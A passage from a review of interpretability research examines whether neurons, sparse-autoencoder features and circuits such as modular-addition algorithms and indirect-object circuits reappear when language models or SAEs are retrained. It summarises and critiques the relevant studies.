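Nandan and colleagues then set the universal neurons to zero and found that the model's predictions changed substantially, most of all when they ablated the first layer. This is useful evidence that recurring neurons affect the model's output. But these neurons tend to have large weights, so a fair comparison would ablate other neurons with equally large weights. They also report that ablating all the non-universal neurons had minimal effect. Taken literally, this means that about 94 per cent of the model's MLP neurons contribute almost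 nothing to its predictions. That would be extraordinary, and someone should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

### Does recurrence rise with model size?

The share of universal neurons may fall as models get larger, since it was 4.16 per cent in GPT2-small and 1.27 per cent in GPT2-medium. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility but leave the question open. Pythia-160M has as many MLP neurons as GPT2-small, but its share of universal neurons is less than a third as large, so something other than size must matter too.

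*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on model size, but for a different kind of recurrence, between models from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5). The researchers paired models of similar size, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons as a match, which they call "Rosetta neurons", if each was the other's most highly correlated neuron on about 10 million tokens.

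The number of matches grew in proportion to xᵅ, where x is the number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α is below 1, the number of recurring neurons rises with model size while their share falls. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With α = 0.6, that 50-fold increase would produce about 10 times as many recurring neurons, but their share would fall by about 80%. Image models showed the same trend. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no trend, so the matching procedure alone can't explain the result.

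Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by competition for neurons. They assume that networks use superposition and dedicate a neuron only to a feature that is important enough. A larger network has room for more dedicated neurons, which recur because the same features are important in other networks. But it also represents many more minor features, which it mixes together in its own way. If this is right, recurring neurons should become more selective with size and the rest should not, which is what the researchers observed. The good fit of the curves supports the explanation less strongly, since each family has only a few model sizes and many steadily rising counts look straight on a logarithmic plot.

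*Complete or Sparse* (2026) also links selectivity to recurrence. It scored neurons by how selectively they respond, and compared each score with the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another network. The relationship was positive for all twelve ordered pairs of four image networks, and positive but weaker among GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. The language test used the 100,000 most common single words from Wikipedia, so it couldn't reveal neurons whose responses depend on context. The study found the same relationship between the visual cortices of two macaques, though with only 58 and 110 recorded neurons.

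These results don't show what happens when we retrain one large model with a new seed. Models from different families differ in their training data as well as their initial weights, which makes matches harder to find in Dravid and colleagues' comparison than after a change of seed alone. But their matching rule has no minimum correlation, which makes matches easier to find. We can't convert their counts into Gurnee and colleagues' percentages.

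The models needed for a direct test now exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that performance and training were largely stable across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) used multiple Pythia seeds to track attention to the previous token. It found that, between models of different sizes, this behaviour developed on more similar schedules when both models were larger. This hints that larger models may be more alike in some respects, but the result is about when an attention behaviour develops and doesn't show whether the same neurons reappear.

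### Is a neuron's index an implementation detail?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a science of AI should explain why training produces the behaviour it does, and that its explanations should therefore apply to more than one set of weights. They write that if the neurons in a mechanism are unstable, "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an implementation detail, and a theory should instead describe the mechanism at a level that stays the same.

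Their argument is conditional, and the main evidence they cite for the condition is a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues. The study found that high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, while the neurons involved changed considerably. The low share of universal neurons in GPT-2 is more direct evidence about retraining. Within a single training run, an index is more useful than their argument implies, since most universal neurons in Nandan and colleagues' models stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next.

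Biderman and colleagues also give an example of how studying only finished models can mislead researchers. Researchers once thought that neurons that respond to a single output class were a promising way to understand networks. Later work found that these neurons harmed performance. Further work found that they were left over from early training, so a neuron can be easy to interpret without being important to the finished network.

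Retraining a network does not preserve its neurons' index numbers, but a neuron with the same function may still appear under a different number. If neuron 347 detects indirect objects, the claim worth testing is that some neuron in the retrained network does too. Such claims are true for a minority of neurons. If a network has a neuron for the letter "k" or for the start of a text, there is a reasonable chance that a retrained copy has one as well, but a neuron picked at random from GPT-2 is unlikely to have a counterpart.

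A second network may still perform a neuron's function without having a counterpart to that neuron, so a search for a single match can miss it. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) warns that comparing neurons directly can confuse a difference in coordinates with a difference in what networks compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives a detailed example, although it compares a "teacher" network with a "student" rather than two seeds. The student had no neuron that closely matched the teacher's neuron 4300. Its neuron 1224 also detected an opening bracket before a citation, but the two neurons' activations had a correlation of only 0.39 and their outputs pointed in almost unrelated directions. Along the teacher neuron's output direction, neuron 1224 contributed −6.2, which is the wrong sign, but the student as a whole reached +1.8, with the largest contributions coming from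 neurons for dashes, commas and digits.

A neuron can have a specific function in its own network even if it has no counterpart in any other. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 100 neurons that controlled verb agreement in the model they studied, and that finding holds whether or not another training run would produce the same circuits.

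## Do features found by sparse autoencoders recur more reliably than neurons?

Superposition is a reason to expect SAE features to recur more reliably than neurons. If two networks mix the same features into their neurons differently, an SAE that undoes the mixing should find the same features in both. The main studies instead test whether two SAEs trained on the same network find the same features, which is an easier test. In these studies, from 30 per cent to more than 90 per cent of features recurred, depending on the model, the SAE and the matching rule.

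### Why two dictionaries can be equally good

In the standard ReLU version of an SAE, an encoder computes the feature strengths f, and a decoder turns them into x̂, an approximation of the activation vector x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The number λ sets the balance between reconstruction error and sparsity, so a larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input. Whether a TopK feature is active therefore depends on the other features' scores as well as its own, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*.

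Training usually fixes the length of each feature's decoder vector at 1, so features cannot be rescaled the way ReLU neurons can. Their order is still arbitrary, so researchers match them by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Different sets of directions can have the same loss. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a TopK SAE has three features but can activate only one per input. If the features are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, an input at an angle φ from the nearest feature has a squared error of sin²φ, which averages 0.29 over the circle. Features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees give the same average error with the same sparsity. Yet the closest match between the two dictionaries has a cosine of only 0.5, so by most standards they share no features, even though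 both describe the same plane.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE trained on part of the data will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold. Both must optimise the same objective, there must be enough data to represent that objective, training must get close to a best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. The circle violates the last condition, and extra data wouldn't help. Training can also get stuck in different local optima, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain the differences they found between real SAEs.

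### Retraining the SAE on a frozen network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only their random initial weights differed.

They paired the features one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

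The result barely changed when Paulo and Belrose matched each feature to its nearest neighbour instead of forcing features into pairs. When they compared nine SAEs instead of two, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the curve that fitted best levelled off above zero.

Overlap fell with larger dictionaries or more features active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs also shared more features with one another than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies with smaller ReLU SAEs found that more than 90 per cent of features recurred on GPT-2.

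The recurrence rates of 30 and 42 per cent for SAE features come from an easier test than the 1 to 5 per cent for GPT-2 neurons, so they do not show that SAE features are more stable. Gurnee and colleagues retrained the language model, whereas Paulo and Belrose kept it frozen and retrained only the SAE. If the model is frozen, all of its neurons recur, because nothing in the network has changed. SAE features are therefore less reproducible than neurons for describing one frozen network.

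The comparison is harder for retrained networks because both the network's representation and the SAE's way of dividing it up may change. A 2024 study by Lan and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models. This is encouraging, but two dictionaries can span similar spaces while sharing few individual features, as in the circle example.

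### Can researchers make the features consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that the field gave up on reproducible features too early. They want researchers to report a consistency score for every SAE method, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity, and to develop shared benchmarks for it. Their score pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one and takes the average absolute cosine:

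PW-MCC = (1/n) max Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|

where the sum runs over the n pairs and the maximum is over all possible pairings.

Song and colleagues argue for stable features partly on practical grounds. People spend a lot of effort labelling features, and if the features change with every run, the labels can't be reused. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge from it by editing a feature also assume that the feature is a well-defined target. Song and colleagues accept that exploratory work doesn't need this much stability, since a feature can suggest a useful hypothesis without appearing in every run, but they don't accept this for claims about causes or safety.

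Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to think that features can recur. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the same data exactly with at most k active features per input, and neither can produce the same vector from two different sets of feature strengths with at most k nonzero values. If the data are varied enough, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. They tested the idea on synthetic data with 16 true features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. TopK SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs.

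This theorem is less reassuring for language models. It requires perfect reconstruction, but real SAEs always leave part of the activation unexplained, which matters for the question of a ceiling. The data set that guarantees uniqueness is also enormous. For n features, it contains k·C(n, k)² inputs, which is 940,800 even for the toy problem with 16 features. The SAEs did well on that problem with 50,000, so the condition is much stricter than necessary, and we can't use the theorem to work out how much real data is enough.

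Agreement between runs also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 80 true features and a dictionary with room for 160, the learned features matched the true ones well (0.95), but two runs matched each other less well (0.77) because each filled the spare entries differently. With 800 true features and room for 80, the match with the true features fell to 0.75 and the match between runs fell to 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers can't tell which dictionary size would avoid both problems.

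On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features had an average consistency score of about 0.80. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so this shows what is attainable rather than what is typical. An average of 0.80 also doesn't show how many pairs of features would pass a cosine threshold of 0.7. All would pass if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, but only half would if half the pairs had 1.00 and the other half 0.60. The score therefore doesn't contradict the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found. The two studies also used different layers and dictionary sizes.

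Studies disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK among the best, while Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than ReLU. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights, and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing in another SAE. They count a feature as reappearing if the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and that of a feature in the other SAE is at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. They then compared other SAE types on the same layer.

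| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

These results match Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable, but ReLU SAEs also reconstruct the activations less accurately. Greater stability doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, explains as much variance as the best TopK SAE with a third as many unstable features. The disagreement with Song and colleagues is unresolved, but it probably arises partly because their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered their average stability.

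In the main TopK setting, the share of unstable features fell as Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens. They had more success by pooling features from several SAEs, removing duplicates and starting a new SAE from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had more stable features. This method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

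Ordinary quality measures are a poor guide to whether features are stable. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens from the same model, Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million tokens, a variant of TopK had nearly the same reconstruction quality as the reference but shared only 2.2 per cent of its features. With 50 million tokens, it shared 28.9 per cent. For ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28.4 to 47.3 per cent with the same increase in data. These figures may overestimate how many features SAEs trained from different seeds would share. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless they started from the same initial weights.

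### How a threshold creates turnover

In real language models, nobody knows the true features, so a low overlap between two SAEs could mean that only one found them or that neither did. Synthetic data avoid this problem. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, used 384 true features with random directions in 100 dimensions. Each input mixed three of these features, chosen at random, and each SAE could learn 1,024 features.

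They score a true feature i by its best match among the learned directions a₁, …, a_M:

cᵢ = max |cos(aₘ, vᵢ)|

where vᵢ is the true direction. The feature recovery rate at threshold t is the share of true features with cᵢ ≥ t. The threshold, 0.927, followed a published formula based on how close the true features are to each other.

Across three training seeds, 55 per cent of the features were recovered by some seeds but not by all three. Yet the average cᵢ was 0.902, 0.907 and 0.901, a difference of at most 0.0054. The three runs would look almost identical to anyone who compared only these averages.

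A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Features A and B score 0.94 and 0.91 in one run, then 0.91 and 0.94 in the next. The average stays at 0.925 and the recovery rate at 50 per cent, but A has gone from recovered to missed and B from missed to recovered, although each score changed by only 0.03. A hard threshold separates 0.92 from 0.93 but not 0.93 from 1.00, so a small change near the cut-off can matter more than a large one elsewhere. With average scores just below 0.927, many of the features were near the cut-off.

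Most of the contrast comes from the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, each run recovered at least 97 per cent of the features and the three runs had only 26 misses in total, so at most 7 per cent of features can have changed status. The 55 per cent figure also depends on the number of seeds. Between two runs, 37 per cent of features changed status on average, and adding seeds would raise the share on which at least one run disagrees.

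The three runs agreed on which features they recovered only slightly more than chance would predict. At the strict threshold, they recovered 25, 33 and 22 per cent of the features. If each had recovered a random selection of the same size, 59 per cent of the features would have been recovered in some runs but not others, compared with the 55 per cent observed. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of runs is between 0.03 and 0.09. But every feature in this test was equally common and had a random direction, so there was little to make some features consistently easier to find than others. Real features vary much more, so the turnover in a language model could be lower.

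Tajfar and Tajfar's experiment is small and unreplicated. They are independent researchers, and they say that AI agents drafted the proofs, code and text under their direction. They also derive conditions that guarantee a feature will stay recovered after a given change to the dictionary. These guarantees always held in their tests, but they could not show that any feature was recovered between dictionaries trained from different seeds.

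### Features in random networks

A feature that recurs could still be an artefact of the data or the method. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training TopK SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They first used the models as they were before training. They then replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, both with and without keeping the trained word embeddings.

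The researchers then sampled 100 features from each SAE and asked a language model to explain each one from examples of text that activated it. To score each explanation, they gave a language model texts with highlighted words and had it use the explanation to judge which highlights marked real activations. In many settings, the scores for random networks were similar to those for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the method can give low scores when there is nothing to find.

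This probably happens for the same reason that probes worked on a randomised BERT. Random layers don't erase information about the input words, so an SAE can still find the pattern that a word like "percent" produces. Heap and colleagues accept that such a feature may correctly describe what a random network does, but it isn't evidence of anything the network learned. They found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers. So the two kinds of network have different features, but the standard score doesn't detect the difference.

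Other results limit how broadly this finding applies. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap in their smallest models than in their largest. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily rare the way words are.

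Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their retraining test on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Explanation scores could still be high, but the share of stable features was much lower than in the trained model across a wide range of matching thresholds. This comparison provides the null baseline that a claim of stability needs. It shows that the recurring features in the trained GPT-2 are not simply a product of the SAE method, although the evidence so far comes from one small model.

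### Which features recur

Common features recur much more reliably than rare ones. Song and colleagues grouped the features of their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often they were active and measured how similar each feature was to its counterpart in another run.

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
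| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

How often a feature fires is an imperfect guide to whether it recurs. Paulo and Belrose found the same pattern at the extremes, but many features that appeared in only one of their nine SAEs fired more often than features shared by all nine.

A feature's stability also varies with what it responds to. In GPT-2, unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones tended to respond to phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 predicted from the explanation alone whether a feature was stable, with 88 per cent accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed four unstable features for every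 stable one, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity, and removing the stable ones still did more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

A clear label is weaker evidence that a feature will recur. Features shared by more SAEs had better explanations on average, but Paulo and Belrose found some features with good explanations and no counterpart in another SAE. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had an explanation score of 0.87 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, often in other languages, and the two had an alignment of only 0.10. An analyst who trained only the second SAE might never learn that the model represents those citations.

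Many unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing, as in the circle example. In GPT-2, they rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied a similar subspace in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs kept finding roughly the same plane. This shows that shared planes can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in real models.

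## Do the same circuits and algorithms reappear after retraining?

Two networks could solve a task by the same method even if they have few neurons in common, much as two programs can use the same sorting algorithm with different variable names. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on small networks that do arithmetic, where they can work out the whole computation and compare it across training runs.

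### Adding numbers on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Networks that learn this task often represent each number a as a point on a circle:

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

Here p is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets the spacing of the points. With p = 12 and k = 1, each number is 30 degrees further round than the last. A network can then add two numbers by adding their angles, using the identities

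cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees, which add up to 390, the same direction as 30, the angle for 1. The answer 1 scores 1.00 and its neighbour 2 scores 0.87. Networks usually use several values of k at once, and adding the scores makes the right answer stand out more.

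Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered this method in 2023. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named it the clock, and found that some networks use a different method, which they named the pizza. A pizza network doesn't multiply the coordinates of the two points. It averages them, which gives the midpoint

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For example, 10 + 3 and 8 + 5 both equal 1 on the 12-hour circle. The midpoint for 10 + 3 is at 15 degrees, 0.26 from the centre, and the midpoint for 8 + 5 is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195 degrees and a distance of 0.71.

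To turn the line into an answer, the network has to double the angle, so that 15 and 195 degrees both become 30. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention performs more easily than ReLU neurons do.

The pizza's score for answer c is

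|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. The factor is close to zero when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour circle, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles with different spacings mostly solves this problem. A pizza network trained with p = 59 got 32.8 per cent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

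Two measurements distinguish the methods. The first compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each input's representation. A pizza network responds to both inputs in the same way, because it uses only their average. The second, "distance irrelevance", is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on a − b and higher if it doesn't.

| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
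|---|---|---|
| Similarity of response to the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

In the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each circle. The clock formula still explained about 75 per cent, so an analyst who knew only the clock formula might have wrongly accepted it.

The choice between clock and pizza depended mostly on the architecture, so this example is less relevant to retraining than it first appears. The pizza network above had fixed attention that weighted both inputs equally. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks above a certain threshold mostly learned the clock and those below it mostly learned the pizza. The threshold was higher in wider networks. Retraining with the same settings and a new seed would often lead to the same method.

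The two methods also cover only a minority of the networks. By a strict definition, 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers arranged their numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or in more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left those networks for future study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders after division by several suitable numbers. For example, 10 is the only number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. With p = 59 and k = 15, a neuron that responds strongly to one number responds again 59/15 ≈ 3.93 steps later, so it picks out roughly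 every fourth number. Neurons with other values of k pick out different sets, and together they identify the answer. The paper shows this pattern in both a clock network and a pizza network.

So whether two networks use the same algorithm can depend on how much detail we use to describe it. The more general description covers both networks, but only the more detailed one predicts that a pizza network will give weak scores to nearly opposite numbers.

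### What a new seed changes

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) directly tested whether the same circuits and algorithms reappear after retraining, using a broader set of tasks that includes modular addition. In one task, the network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both in sequence.

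According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network converts the reorderings a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

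Each task has a fixed list of basic matrix systems, called irreducible representations, and a network can solve the task using different selections from the list. For reordering five objects, the simplest system is "sign", which assigns a reordering 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another, "standard", uses 4 × 4 matrices. For addition modulo 113, the systems correspond to 56 different ways of spacing the numbers around a circle.

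Chughtai and colleagues studied one network for the five-object task in detail. Of its 128 neurons, 119 worked with the standard system, 7 worked with the sign system and 2 were always off. When they removed the part of the neurons' activity that represented the product of the standard matrices, the network's loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, well above the roughly 4.8 expected from random guessing.

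They then trained networks on seven tasks with two architectures and four seeds each. They concluded that all these networks used the same general algorithm, but the matrix systems varied from seed to seed. Across 50 seeds on the five-object task, most networks used two systems, usually the sign and standard systems. Some used more systems or different ones, and none used the six-dimensional system. The networks consistently learned the sign system first.

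Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence that networks share general principles ("weak universality") but not specific features and circuits ("strong universality"). Someone who knew the algorithm could list the possible circuits before training a new network, but could not predict which ones it would learn.

Chughtai and colleagues' evidence is weakest for the multiplication step, where the product of the matrices explained only 11 per cent of the variation in the standard neurons' activations. They suggest that some of the rest is a by-product of multiplying with ReLU neurons, and removing it did no harm. But their account still specifies what the neurons compute more firmly than how they compute it, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ.

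### Attention heads that change jobs

Nobody has a complete account of a language model to compare across seeds, so researchers look at circuits for particular tasks. A popular one is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, describe a three-step circuit for this in Pythia models:

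1. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. "S-inhibition" heads use this information to direct later heads away from John.
3. "Name-mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output, while "copy-suppression" heads lower the score of "John".

Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using up to 154 checkpoints per model over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual attention heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began to act as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main head for continuing sequences, such as Thursday to Friday, lost that function late in training, just as a head in another layer gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly level throughout.

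To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, they identified the heads that performed each function at each checkpoint. They then divided the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the next step. For example, if ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name-movers reduces the model's preference for "Mary" by 1.5, and ablating all input to the name-movers reduces it by 2.5, the S-inhibition heads account for 60 per cent of the effect. The actual figures were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step, and they didn't shift sharply when heads changed function.

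This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the components that carry it out. But with a figure just above 50 per cent, much of a step could still work in some other way, which could change without affecting the result. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability on only one task, with 70 prompts. They caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms and that other model families may behave differently.

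Biderman and colleagues rely on this study in their argument about neurons, but it tested attention heads and whole MLP blocks, not individual neurons. It also didn't retrain any model with a new seed. Its closest substitute is the comparison between model sizes, since each size is a separate training run. The general algorithm was similar across sizes, although the circuit in Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the larger models used in the first step. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, whose components changed less during training.

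In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, they found two heads in layer 3 whose attention from "lamb" to the word before it grew as the model got better at the task. Ablating the heads they had identified made the model worse at the task. They then repeated their analysis of training on versions of the model trained from other random seeds. According to Biderman and colleagues, the heads most responsible for the behaviour were in different layers in different seeds.

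A claim about these heads therefore shouldn't specify a layer, and the label "disambiguation head" may overstate what they do. The smallest model was poor at the task, explaining 15 per cent of the variation in human judgments of how related two uses of a word are, compared with 52 per cent for a model with 410 million parameters. The small model's heads were also sensitive to changes in the phrasing, as when Rivière and Trott inserted words between the clue and the ambiguous word ("tense kind of atmosphere") or used a verb as the clue. Several heads in the larger model were much more robust to these changes, but we don't know whether those heads recur across seeds.

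One way to avoid depending on location is to look for the function anywhere in the network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* does this for previous-token attention by recording the highest value that any head reaches in each seed.

### Comparing algorithms without describing them

These comparisons all require researchers to work out the algorithm first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't require this. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They can't examine every network, so they create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm.

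The test then asks whether model 1's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of model 2, where "closer" means that a linear transformation converts one set into the other more accurately. It repeats the comparison starting from model 2. If the models share an algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The score, "congruity", is

1 − |s/n − 1|

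where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times, out of 2n, that a model's own variant was at least as close. If this happens in 14 of 20 comparisons over 10 rounds, s/n is 1.4 and congruity is 0.6. If it happens every time, congruity is 0.

The formula can also give a perfect score to models that are easy to tell apart. Suppose model 1's variants are all very similar to it, while model 2's variants are all further from model 2 than model 1 is. Then s/n is exactly 1, and so is congruity. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal the problem.

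Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They designed six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting. They built each one into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so intermediate scores may indicate related algorithms.

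They then applied it to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. If those studies are right, the algorithm for this task is stable across model sizes but not across families.

It isn't clear that congruity detected the algorithm in this case. Models in the same family also share training data and many architectural choices, which could make their activations similar. A better test would use models from one family with different algorithms, or models from different families with the same algorithm. The method also required circuits that other researchers had already found, since Sun and Toneva needed to know which components they could safely alter. They compared models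 of different sizes and families, but not models trained from different seeds.

### Are retrained networks rotated copies?

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, makes a bolder claim: separately trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function in rotated coordinates. It concerns the vector h that each layer of a transformer reads and updates. As with word embeddings, the coordinates of h are largely arbitrary. If we replace h with Rh, where R is a rotation, and replace the reading weights W₁ with W₁Rᵀ, every neuron receives the same input as before:

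(W₁Rᵀ)(Rh) = W₁h

An analyst who used the first model's feature directions to find the same features in the second would then be looking in the wrong directions. For example, if a feature points along the first axis in one model and the second axis in the other, a tool that reads only the first axis will miss it in the second model. A 90-degree rotation will align the two directions.

McCann tested the idea on a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters, trained to match brackets, and on nine seeds of Pythia-70M. An SAE trained on one seed usually failed on another, often reconstructing its activations less accurately than always predicting their average would. McCann then ran both networks on the same inputs and calculated the single rotation that best aligned their activations. With this rotation applied, the Pythia SAE explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance in the other seeds'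 activations.

The rotations also looked random. For a rotation in d dimensions, the squared distance from no rotation at all is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

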